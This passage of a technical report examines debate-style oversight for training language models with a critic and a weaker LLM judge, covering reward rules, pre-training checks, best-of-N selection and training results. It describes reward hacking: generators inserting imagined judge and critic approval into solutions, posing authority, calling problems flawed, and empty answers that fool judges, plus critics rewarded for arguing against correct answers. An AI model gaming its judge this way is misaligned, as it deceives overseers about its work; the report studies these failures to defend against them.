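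The critic helps only if its critiques lower the scores of wrong answers more than those of correct ones. In the example, the wrong solution starts 0.1 ahead, so the critic has to lower its score by over 0.1 more than the correct one's. The wrong solution's score falls by 0.5 and the correct one's by 0.1, so the correct solution ends up ahead. If the critic made only a vague complaint that lowered the wrong solution's score to 0.85, the wrong solution would still score higher. And if the critic could persuade the judge to score any solution 0.1, both would get the same reward and the generator would learn nothing about correctness.

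The formula assumes the strongest possible critique, but in training the generator faces whatever the current critic writes. Rewarding the critic with 1 − r is meant to close this gap over time. Kenton and colleagues think it essential to train the critic alongside the generator, because preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone. Arcadia Alignment found that an untrained critic worked about as well as an optimised one, but its optimisation selected the best of many sampled answers and critiques instead of updating a model's weights. The group suggests that this selection may have been too weak for a better critic to matter.

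### Training both players at once

In the DeepMind protocol, one model plays both roles under different prompts, and training in either role updates the same weights. This saves memory, but learning one role may interfere with learning the other.

Each player's private reasoning is hidden from its opponent and the judge, and does not count toward the word limit. The critic can therefore check several suspected errors and report only the one it confirms. When Arcadia Alignment turned private reasoning off to save money, critics often listed a few supposed flaws, realised they were not flaws, and found a real one only after giving the judge good reason to distrust them.

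A low score could come from a poor solution or a sharp critique, so the training method also needs a way to assign credit to individual turns. Kenton and colleagues choose one turn at random for each question. The policy generates any earlier turns once, writes several alternatives for the chosen turn, and then generates any later turns once for each alternative. Only the alternatives for the chosen turn contribute to the update.

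Suppose the algorithm chooses one turn and has the policy write four alternatives for it. If it chooses the solution turn, the policy writes four solutions and one critique of each, and training favours the solutions that scored best. If it chooses the critique turn, the policy writes one solution and four critiques of it. Because all four critiques address the same solution, none scores higher merely because its solution was easier to criticise. The comparison between solutions is less reliable, because a bad solution can score well if its critique is weak.

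When one player improves, the problem the other one faces also changes. To keep training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, to a quarter of its value in the single-player runs.

Other experiments give each role its own weights. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) does this for a variant called prover–estimator debate. The prover splits a claim into smaller ones, the estimator assigns each a probability of being true, and the prover picks the one whose probability it rates as most wrong. They then repeat the process on that claim. The estimator's penalty is (y − p)², where p is its probability and y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The penalty for giving a false claim a probability of 0.9 is therefore 0.81, compared with 0.36 for a probability of 0.6.

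Guan and Hou updated the estimator every iteration and the prover every fifth iteration. The players learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that the models' size is not the whole explanation. But their experiment is weak evidence about larger models, because both players were 1-billion-parameter models and the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability even before training.

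### Must the critic oppose the answer?

Kenton and colleagues tried two prompts for the critic. In the first, they described it as an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. In the second, they told it to give the strongest evidence against the solution, never to suggest that the solution was correct, and to point the judge to the part most worth checking if it could find no error.

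The choice of prompt made little difference, because the critic's reward was 1 − r in both cases, where r is the judge's score for the solution. Suppose the judge would give a correct solution 0.8 without a critique. A critic that confirms the solution might raise this to 0.95 and earn 0.05, while one that objects might lower it to 0.6 and earn 0.4. Training therefore penalized honest agreement, and critics given either prompt learned to attack and nitpick.

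In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind defend one-sided critics, comparing the critic to a defence attorney who makes the best available case whatever the facts. They accept that the critic may lie, because they care only about whether the generator's first answer is correct. An earlier study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), tested a similar rule without training, in which one debater chose an answer and the other had to oppose it. Without an opponent, weak judges did slightly better when the first debater was right but much worse when it was wrong.

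In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky and colleagues instead let the critic agree or disagree with the answer. Their experiments also involved no training. The critic reasons about the answer, then commits to a position it can't change later. They argue that this makes the critic more like a checker than an advocate. The judge can then learn something from the critic's agreement, and the critic never has to invent faults in a correct answer. A researcher commenting on their post objected that this is a more complicated grader rather than adversarial debate, and that oversight methods need testing against real opposition.

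Another reason to let the critic agree applies when it shares weights with the generator. If the critic must always disagree, the model that users receive has also been trained to attack correct answers. Kenton and colleagues measured the accuracy of the generator's answers and left effects on deception to future work.

### Dividing the reward

A critic is only really free to agree if the reward allows it. Elasky and colleagues propose a mixed-sum rule that they have not yet used in training. When the players disagree, the winner gains and the loser pays. When they agree, neither gets anything unless both are wrong, in which case both pay. With rewards of 1 and −1, and assuming that the judge is always right, the payoffs are:

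| Generator's answer | Critic | Generator's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | agrees | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | disagrees | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong | agrees | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | disagrees | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the critic thinks the answer is wrong with probability p. On average, it earns −p by agreeing and p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, by disagreeing, so disagreeing is better when p is above one third. The critic therefore agrees with answers it thinks are more than two-thirds likely to be right and challenges the rest, whereas under the constant-sum rule it never gains by agreeing.

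Under the mixed rule, a correct answer earns the generator 1 if the critic challenges it but 0 if the critic accepts it, so the generator could earn more by giving correct answers that look wrong. Because the rewards don't sum to a constant, the rule also loses the guarantee that the players can never both gain from the same change in behaviour.

*RLAC* (2025) describes another way to reward the critic, for tasks where an outside tool can check individual claims. An answer counts as correct only if it passes every relevant check, such as every test of a program or every fact in a biography. Running every check is impractical or impossible, so the critic proposes one it predicts the answer will fail. If the tool confirms the failure, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

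In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote eight-sentence biographies. Training it with this rule took 76,800 calls to the fact checker, compared with 438,949 for a method that checked every claim. The share of correct facts was also slightly higher, at 88.9% compared with 86.7%. A critic can't win by bluffing under this rule, but few tasks that need an LLM judge have such a checker.

### Rebuttals and turn order

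A rebuttal lets the generator defend itself against a false critique. Suppose the critic wrongly claims that a correct solution contains an arithmetic error, and its score falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The generator can write out the calculation and win most of that back. A wrong solution should gain less, because the generator has no honest reply to a real error. With a rebuttal b, the game becomes

max over a of [ min over c of ( max over b of J(a, c, b) ) ].

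In Kenton and colleagues' setup, the judge still rules on the original answer, so the generator can't use the rebuttal to correct it. Both of the generator's turns receive the same reward.

Rebuttals take more compute and give the generator another chance to mislead the judge. Elasky and colleagues found that removing them made no clear difference. On programming problems, with the strongest pair of models they tested there, the judge scored 0.833 with rebuttals and 0.846 without, on a scale where 1 means it recognises every right and wrong answer. They measured this without training, and say rebuttals could still matter during training. In Arcadia Alignment's tests, rebuttals improved the generator's answers on programming problems and visual puzzles but made formal proofs worse. Kenton and colleagues saw a benefit only after they weakened the judge. A developer could reasonably start without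 rebuttals and add them if the judge needs more help.

The critic has an advantage because it must see the solution before replying and can tailor its attack, while the generator has to prepare for any attack. If the generator gets no rebuttal, the critic also has the last word. Kenton and colleagues see some merit in this imbalance because it forces the generator to write very convincing solutions.

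Players can write later turns simultaneously. In Elasky and colleagues' version, both players see only the earlier turns when they write their rebuttals, so neither can tailor its rebuttal to the other's. The drawback is that neither can answer the other's newest point until the next round, if there is one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a debate format with the same restriction.

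Whether debaters speak in turn or simultaneously may not matter much. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) measures how much better debaters score when they argue for the truth. In preliminary tests with two turns, the advantage was 1.39 for sequential debates and 1.38 for simultaneous ones. With four turns, it was 1.37 and 1.42. But the debaters were not trained to exploit the turn order, which could matter more in a long training run.

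### Anthropic's trained judge

A frozen judge is simple and needs no answer key, but its errors stay fixed while the policy learns to exploit them. The alternative is to train the judge too. Anthropic tried this with models based on Claude 2 and described the results in its *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*.

The task was reading comprehension, with two possible answers to each question. Two copies of the model read the passage, and each argued for a different answer. The judge saw only their arguments. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the passage, and the researchers told the judge to trust only verified ones. Earlier models had failed to engage with each other over several rounds, so each debater wrote a single opening statement without seeing its opponent's.

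Each debater's reward was the judge's logit for its answer minus the logit for the other answer, so a decisive win earned more than a narrow one. Logits are the raw scores a model computes before turning them into probabilities. If the judge gave answer A a logit of 2.0 and answer B a logit of 0.5, the debater arguing for A got 1.5 and the other got −1.5.

The researchers trained the judge to predict the correct answer from the debate. Over 50 steps, its accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, trained on the same questions without the debates, stayed at about 67%. The first judge's improvement therefore depended on the arguments, although some of it may have come from the debaters, who were also improving.

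Training a judge this way requires questions with known answers, which the tasks that most need debate lack. As a next step, the update suggests training the judge on tasks with answer keys, freezing it, and then training the debaters on a new task. Whether this works depends on how well the judge's skill transfers to the new task.

### Undecided debates

The research plan behind Anthropic's experiments also allowed a debate to end without a decision if neither side made a complete and convincing case. This option was meant to address obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater hides an error in a chain of reasoning so complicated that nobody can find it. A judge that has to pick a winner might reward that debater. In the reported training runs, however, the judge had to choose between two answers.

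Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws in preliminary experiments, and the results were no better than with the judge alone, or were worse. They do not explain why, but draws may have encouraged the generator to confuse the judge. If a draw gives each player a reward of 0.5 and a wrong answer that the judge can follow earns 0.2, the generator gains by making the wrong answer too confusing to judge. Giving both players zero for a draw would remove this incentive but would also punish correct answers to hard questions.

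Averaging eight verdicts allows for some uncertainty. When the verdicts split four to four, each player gets 0.5, even though every verdict names a winner.

### What the developer keeps, and what it costs

The deployed model produces only the generator's first turn. Users don't have to wait or pay for a debate, but they also get no critique to help them check the answer. Irving and colleagues planned for this kind of deployment in 2018, though they noted that a model could also simulate debates after training to strengthen its answers.

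The extra work happens during training. The table below shows the work needed to train on eight solutions, assuming that the algorithm generates eight alternatives at the chosen turn, picks each turn equally often, and collects eight verdicts from the judge on each exchange.

| Setup | Solutions written | Critiques written | Rebuttals written | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 8 | 0 | 0 | 64 |
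| With a critic | 9 | 16 | 0 | 128 |
| With a critic and a rebuttal | 10 | 17 | 24 | 192 |

*Calculated from the branching method described earlier, with an assumed group size of eight.*

With a critic, only half the questions train the generator's solutions, so the algorithm needs twice as many questions to give the generator the same amount of training. The judge also has to read more text for each verdict. Critiques are short, but the private reasoning behind them may not be. Because the learning rate is lower, the policy also needs more steps to reach its best accuracy.

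Memory use depends on whether the players share weights. Kenton and colleagues estimate that separate models would double it.

The software also becomes more complicated. Besides generating and scoring answers, as a single-player system does, a debate system has to run the turns in order, hide each player's private reasoning from the other, branch at the right turn, and assign each reward to the right player. A mistake in any of these could change the game without causing an obvious failure. For example, if the critic's private reasoning reached the judge, it could reveal that the critic had found no real error.

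## Testing before training whether a critic will help the judge

Debate training takes more compute than training against a judge alone, and the critic may make no difference. A developer can check beforehand with a few hundred questions that have known answers, without updating any weights. The policy answers the questions, a critic comments on the answers, and the judge gives verdicts with and without the comments.

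### The mixed record of debate without training

The most favourable early results came from reading comprehension, where the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in this setting, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). But the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, so part of it came from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked. In debate training on mathematics or code, the judge already has the whole problem and answer, so that part of the advantage is missing.

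*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* covered this harder case in 2024. Debate did not consistently beat a judge that answered the question directly. It did better against consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and no critic replies. But that comparison can make debate look better than it is because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, these experiments assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

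Results also vary with the judge. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of 100 questions about little-known science and technology, and asked judges for their opinion before and after each debate. Human judges improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. The human judges had more room to improve because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Even so, a good result with one judge is weak evidence about another. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) also examines where debate stops helping.

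### Comparing the critic with the judge

Elasky and colleagues looked for a measurement that would predict when debate helps. They used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a model must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. One model wrote an answer, and the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model from the same developer then judged whether the answer was correct. In their version of consultancy, the model that wrote the answer defended it, so it was never assigned a false answer to defend.

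They scored verdicts by macro-F1. Consider the answers that are actually correct. Precision is the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of correct answers that the judge recognises. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong answers. It penalises a judge that approves everything. If 60.8% of answers are correct, that judge's accuracy is 60.8%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.378, because its F1 is 0.756 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones.

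The critic's decision to agree or disagree is also a verdict, so the same measure applies to it.

| Generator and critic / judge | Task | Judge, answer only | Critic | Judge, consultancy | Judge, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
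| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

*Macro-F1. The critics' scores are calculated from the reported shares of right and wrong critic decisions.*

In the first three pairings, the critic classified answers much better than the judge did alone, and debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points. In the last two, the critic had no useful advantage over the judge, and debate made no clear difference. Where debate helped, the judge was about as accurate as the critic.

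Most of the gain over consultancy came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. Verdicts that accepted a wrong answer fell from 18.3% to 8.3% of all verdicts for the Gemini judge, from 27.7% to 18.5% for the Claude judge, and from 16.0% to 8.7% for the Qwen judge. Rejections of correct answers did not increase. For training, accepting fewer wrong answers is more useful than rejecting fewer correct ones, because accepting a wrong answer reinforces it, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

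To help, the critic has to be better than the judge at checking answers. A more obvious test would be whether a model is better at checking answers than at producing them, but this was true in all five pairings, including the two where debate failed.

### Improving the judge first

Part of debate's apparent benefit can come from a poor baseline. Elasky and colleagues originally told the Qwen judge to distrust the generator's defence and construct its own tests. When they removed these instructions, the consultancy score rose from 0.69 to 0.77 and the debate score barely changed, so debate's gain over consultancy fell from 14 points to 7. Replacing the judge with the larger Qwen model while keeping the original prompt cut the gain to 3 points. With both changes, the gain was 2 points, which could be due to chance.

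Improving the prompt or using a larger judge is simpler than debate training, so a developer should try those first. But no prompt suits every judge. The simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in all four formats.

The baseline should also match the planned training run. An ordinary LLM judge reads only the answer, while consultancy adds further argument from the generator, which can make the judge worse. When Elasky and colleagues added competition mathematics in June 2026, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.68 under consultancy and 0.75 under debate, but it also scored 0.75 when it read only the answer.

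A researcher commenting on that update objected to the use of macro-F1. A judge scores higher on macro-F1 if it splits its verdicts evenly, and consultancy makes judges approve more often, so debate might look better even if the judge were guessing. Elasky and colleagues calculated that random judges with the same approval rates as the Qwen judge on code would score 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, so this effect explains about 1 of the 14 points. Plain accuracy also rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three pairings where debate had helped.

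### Verification or testimony

A better critic helps little if the judge cannot tell its good objections from its bad ones. Elasky and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus read transcripts and record whether the judge checked claims for itself or only summarised what the debaters had said.

In one programming task, the program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. It rejected totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample inputs and one trivial case, then accepted the program. When a critic stated the correct limit, the judge checked this claim by writing a new test with three nodes and a requested total of 3. The program built a tree with a total of 5, and the judge rejected the program.

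The gpt-oss judge failed to do this on another problem. The program printed 4 instead of 1 for an input of 0. The critic pointed to that input, although it misreported what the program would print. The judge replied with a table showing a special case for 0 that the program did not contain, and accepted the answer with 99% confidence.

The judges that benefited from debate had done their own checking in 91% to 100% of their correct verdicts. For the gpt-oss judge, this share fell from 82% under consultancy to 31% under debate, and for the small Qwen judge it fell from 67% to 53%. No person checked a sample of Claude's labels, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact percentages.

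But a judge that writes out its checking may still be following the critic. In the June update, the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Questions that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too, which would explain some of the drop. Elasky and colleagues still suspect that much of debate's benefit comes from judges accepting a better classifier's verdicts without scrutiny.

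This would be harmless if the critic stayed honest. In these tests, the critic could agree with an answer and was not rewarded for persuading the judge. It objected to a correct answer on fewer than 2% of the puzzles and between 3% and 11% of the programming problems. Kenton and colleagues' constant-sum reward rewards the critic for lowering the score of every answer, so training would probably make it object to correct answers more often. The most informative transcripts are therefore those in which the critic is wrong, and the critic in the test should have the same instructions as the one in training.

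Collaboration between the models may suit a judge that cannot verify objections better than debate does. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step, and the judge checks the consensus they reach. With one pair of models, this method beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse than debate for two groups of stronger judges.

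### How far to trust five pairings

The critic's lead and the judge's habit of verifying occurred together in three pairings, and neither occurred in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either alone would be enough. The pairings that benefited also contained the most capable models, so general ability may explain the whole pattern. Elasky and colleagues call their rule a hypothesis that fits their own results. They report that debate beat consultancy in five of eight cases, including the mathematics tests.

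The test is cheap, partly because it doesn't need rebuttals. In the pairings that benefited, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94% to 99% of answers. One critique and one verdict for each existing answer cost about $21 for the 976 programming problems with the larger Qwen pair, and about $91 for the 120 puzzles with the Claude pair.

The answer key also needs checking, because errors in it could lead a developer to reject a useful critic. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong answers after a debate and 30% without one. Elasky and colleagues traced this to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests, which marked many reasonable programs as wrong. Their later review found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

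### Selecting answers the judge likes

The tests so far use ordinary answers, but training moves the policy toward answers the judge scores highly. Arcadia Alignment imitates this pressure by sampling many answers to a question, scoring them, and calculating how often the highest-scoring of n answers would be correct.

This does not require new samples for each value of n. Rank a pool of N answers by the judge's score, with rank N for the highest. Now draw n answers at random, with replacement, and keep the highest-ranked one. All n draws have rank r or lower with probability (r/N)ⁿ, so the chance that the winner has exactly rank r is

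P(r) = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

For the top answer of 50 with n = 10, this gives

1 − (49/50)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.817 = 0.183.

The judge's top-ranked answer therefore has an 18% chance of winning, compared with 2% in a single random draw. The second-ranked answer has a 15% chance, and the bottom half combined has about a 0.1% chance. Raising n to 20 increases the top answer's chance to 33%.

The critic's selection works the same way in reverse, favoring the critiques that lower the judge's score most. If an answer has two critiques that lead to scores of 0.8 and 0.2, a critic that picks at random gives an average score of 0.5. A critic that picks the better of two random draws chooses the stronger critique 75% of the time, which lowers the average to 0.35. Arcadia Alignment calculates this average for every answer, ranks the answers by it, and then applies the formula to the generator.

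The result measures the accuracy of the selected answers, which is what debate training is supposed to improve. The judge's verdicts don't have to become more accurate overall, as long as it gives correct answers higher scores on average.

### What best-of-N showed

The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as generator and critic and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model as judge. It covered 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in the formal language Lean). Arcadia Alignment chose questions that Sonnet answered correctly between 5% and 60% of the time, to leave room for improvement. It also tried two other debaters and two other judges.

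Without a critic, stronger selection made the programming answers more convincing to the judge but less often correct, which is reward hacking even though it involves no training. On the visual puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so the judge's score was a useful guide there. Adding a critic raised accuracy on programming and formal proofs and countered the overfitting to the judge's score.

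Adding rebuttals helped except on the proofs. To test whether debate helped only because it added text, Arcadia Alignment gave the generator a thinking budget as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on the proofs.

Selecting stronger critiques produced no overall gain, but its effect varied between questions. One incorrect program calculated the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a branching network. A weak critique tried several small cases, found no error, and left the judge's score at 0.59. A stronger one tried a centre with two neighbours, for which the program's formula gives 6, and the score fell to 0. That critique gave the correct answer as 4 when it is 5, but it was right that the formula was wrong. Selection helped on five of the ten programming questions, usually those where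 some of the critic's attempts found a counterexample. On another question, none of the critiques contained a working counterexample, and selecting the most persuasive ones reduced accuracy.

According to a follow-up comment on the post, averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while searching for the most damaging critique added little, except on programming with rebuttals. A developer could therefore get some benefit from sampling a few critiques per answer. However, Kenton and colleagues' runs with a frozen critic suggest that the critic does need training.

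Best-of-N is expensive even for a few questions. For each question, a pool of 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique takes over 50,000 model calls and costs about $500. Leaving out the rebuttals cuts the number of calls to 2,550.

The judge in the main experiment answered in one word. Letting it reason on the programming questions improved the results when there was no critic but otherwise changed little.

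The larger limitation of best-of-N is that it samples a separate pool of answers for each question. A trick that the policy uses in one answer out of a thousand has only about a 5% chance of appearing in a pool of 50. Even if best-of-N selects it, the trick is no more likely to appear in the next question's pool. In reinforcement learning, rewarding the trick on one question makes the policy more likely to use it on all the others. Arcadia Alignment therefore treats success at best-of-N as necessary but not sufficient for a training run to work.

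### Predicting which loophole the policy will find

Lyu and colleagues address this gap by looking for tricks that work on any question. Their prediction, mentioned earlier, rests on a quantity they call exposure. For a training step with 256 answers, it is the expected number of rewarded empty answers of one kind:

exposure = 256 × p × f,

where p is the policy's rate of writing it and f is the judge's rate of accepting it.

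Suppose the policy writes a lone brace in 2% of its answers and the judge accepts it 69% of the time, while the opener "Thought process:" appears in 0.5% of answers and is accepted 86% of the time. The brace has an exposure of 3.5 and the opener 1.1. The policy would be rewarded for the brace about three times as often, even though testing only the judge would rank the opener as the greater danger.

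The measurements are small compared with a training run. Lyu and colleagues tested 14 kinds of empty answer on 471 problems for each judge. To estimate how often a policy wrote such answers, they sampled 4,000 answers, about 5% of the number in one training run.

Exposure correctly predicted which kind of empty answer would take over in all 12 main runs described earlier, while the judge's acceptance rate alone would have done so in only six. Lyu and colleagues then repeated four runs with a rule blocking one kind of empty answer, and correctly predicted which kind would take over first in three. In six more runs, they planted only two kinds, in at most 3.8% of the policy's fine-tuning examples. Exposure identified the first one exploited in all six, as well as the range of training steps in which exploitation began.

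The failed prediction shows what the formula leaves out. The expected winner had an acceptance rate of 30%, but the judge was already accepting 26% of the policy's answers, so the trick had almost no advantage. GRPO rewards an answer for scoring above its group's average, which suggests a refined score:

p × (f − q) / √(q(1 − q)),

where q is the share of the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts. Take a trick that the judge accepts 60% of the time. On hard problems with q = 0.2, the factor multiplying p is 0.4/0.4 = 1. On easy problems with q = 0.65, it is about −0.1, so training discourages the trick. This fits the earlier finding that exploitation appeared only on hard problems. The refined score also separated exploited from unexploited tricks slightly better than exposure did.

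Exposure predicts only the first takeover. In three of the six runs with two planted tricks, the other trick had replaced the one that took over first by step 300. Blocking the most dangerous trick can therefore leave the next one to spread, so the developer should recalculate exposure after every fix.

The evidence comes from a list of known tricks and one 1.5-billion-parameter policy, which wrote them in only 19 of 174,760 answers before the researchers planted them. The method would also miss errors that are not on the list, such as the tidy solutions with wrong arithmetic that fooled Zhou's judges. The study had no critic, so for debate training the list should also include the critic's tricks, such as invented counterexamples. In that case, p would be measured on critiques of correct answers, and f would be the rate at which the judge believes them.

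### A checklist before training

1. Check the answer key. Read a sample of cases in which the generator and critic agree with each other but not with the key.
2. Improve the judge's prompt, try a larger judge if one is affordable, and record its macro-F1 when it reads only the answers.
3. Measure the critic's macro-F1 on the same answers. If it doesn't clearly beat the judge, use a better critic or don't use debate.
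4. Give the judge one critique per answer, using the prompt planned for training. Continue only if it accepts fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more correct ones.
5. Read the transcripts, starting with those in which the critic is wrong, to see whether the judge checks its claims.
6. Run best-of-N on a few dozen questions of middling difficulty. If stronger selection raises the judge's score but lowers accuracy, change the setup before training.
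7. Calculate the exposure of known tricks on the hardest training questions, fix the worst, and calculate it again.

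## What training runs show about reward hacking and stability

Tests on existing answers can rule out a bad setup, but only a training run can show whether the judge stays accurate as the policy learns to produce answers the judge accepts. In 2026 two groups trained capable models on mathematics with a critic and a weaker LLM judge. The critic led to more accurate answers in both experiments. The judge stayed reliable for most of training in one experiment but rejected more and more correct answers in the other.

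### Measuring whether the judge still works

Average reward can't reveal reward hacking, because it rises whether the answers improve or only look better. Kenton and colleagues therefore compare the judge's verdicts with the answer key throughout training, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects. TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts. The MCC is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and −1 if every verdict is wrong.

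Suppose a generator writes 100 answers, 70 of them correct. The table shows a judge before any hacking, after the generator has learned to fool it, and after a critic has learned to fool it.

| Judge | TP | FP | TN | FN | Answers accepted | Verdicts that are right | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hacking | 63 | 9 | 21 | 7 | 72% | 84% | 0.61 |
| Fooled by the generator | 69 | 27 | 3 | 1 | 96% | 72% | 0.20 |
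| Fooled by the critic | 35 | 3 | 27 | 35 | 38% | 62% | 0.38 |

*Invented numbers, for illustration only.*

In the first row, the numerator is 63 × 21 − 9 × 7 = 1,260 and the denominator is √(72 × 70 × 30 × 28), or about 2,058, which gives 0.61. In the second row, 72% of the verdicts are still right, but accepting every answer would score 70%. The MCC falls to 0.20 because the judge now rejects only three of the 30 wrong answers. The MCC also falls in the third row, where the generator's average reward would go down instead of up.

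A change in the generator's accuracy can shift the MCC a little even if the judge's behavior stays the same. The judge in the first row accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If it kept those rates while the generator's accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, its MCC would fall only from 0.62 to 0.60. A large fall therefore means that the judge has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. This can happen without trickery, because a generator that stops making obvious mistakes leaves the judge with subtler ones to catch. Kenton and colleagues count any decline in MCC during training as reward hacking.

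### The DeepMind result

For their main comparison, Kenton and colleagues used the Gemini models and debate procedure described earlier. They trained on half of a proprietary collection of problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, and measured accuracy on the other half.

The baseline, in which the judge reads only the solution, was run with three random seeds. Debate was run four times, with three word limits for the critic and one alternative prompt, and the results were pooled because the runs looked alike. A single RLVR run, with the answer key as the reward, served as an approximate ceiling.

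| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic (debate) | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key (RLVR) | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a judge instead of the answer key:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45.

The share is a ratio of two small differences, so modest errors change it a lot. If debate's true peak were 73.7%, the bottom of its 95% interval, the share would be 23%. If the RLVR peak were instead 75.9%, the bottom of its interval, the share would be about 66%. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

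### Why holding the peak matters more than raising it

The larger difference came after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, accuracy fell as training continued, while reward kept rising and the judge's MCC declined steadily. Accuracy with debate levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak, and the MCC held steady for much longer.

The peak of 72.6% overstates how well the baseline would do in practice, because a developer without an answer key couldn't tell which checkpoint to keep. In the invented run near the start of this report, accuracy reached 64% at step 200, then dropped to 58% and then 47%. A developer who picked one of those three checkpoints at random would get 56% on average. A run that reached 60% and stayed there would be the better choice, despite its lower peak.

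Slower learning might account for some of the stability. Debate used a lower learning rate and devoted some of its questions to the critic, so the policy had less opportunity to learn reward hacks in a given number of steps. This is probably not the whole explanation, because accuracy stopped rising 40% of the way through training and then held steady until the end. But a baseline run at the same low learning rate would be a fairer comparison.

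### What the generator learned without a critic

The baseline generator's most common trick was to write remarks in its solution as if they came from the judge or the critic. Kenton and colleagues found such remarks in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The generator also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on unjustified shortcuts, and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

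One late solution shows how these tricks work together. In the problem, a boss gives a secretary nine letters in numerical order during the day, putting each on top of a pile. The secretary always types the top letter. At lunch, a colleague learns only that the secretary has already typed letter 8. In how many orders might the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch?

The generator's solution assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch. Any of the first seven letters might remain, so it counted 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it partway through the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and summing k + 2 over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704. The solution also included an imagined review in which the critic found no flaws and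 the judge agreed with each step, and it called the result an "Easy win". The actual judge repeated the argument and accepted 128.

In the debate runs, the generator still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it did not develop the other tricks. The critic could also catch errors that a weak judge would easily miss. One solution minimised an expression by finding when a cubic equation has three real roots, but it applied the test to the cubic's slope instead of the cubic itself. Its answer was about 15.86, close to the true minimum of about 15.97. The critic pointed out in a few sentences that the cubic has only one real root at the supposed minimum, and the judge rejected the solution.

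### Tricks transfer more easily than mathematics

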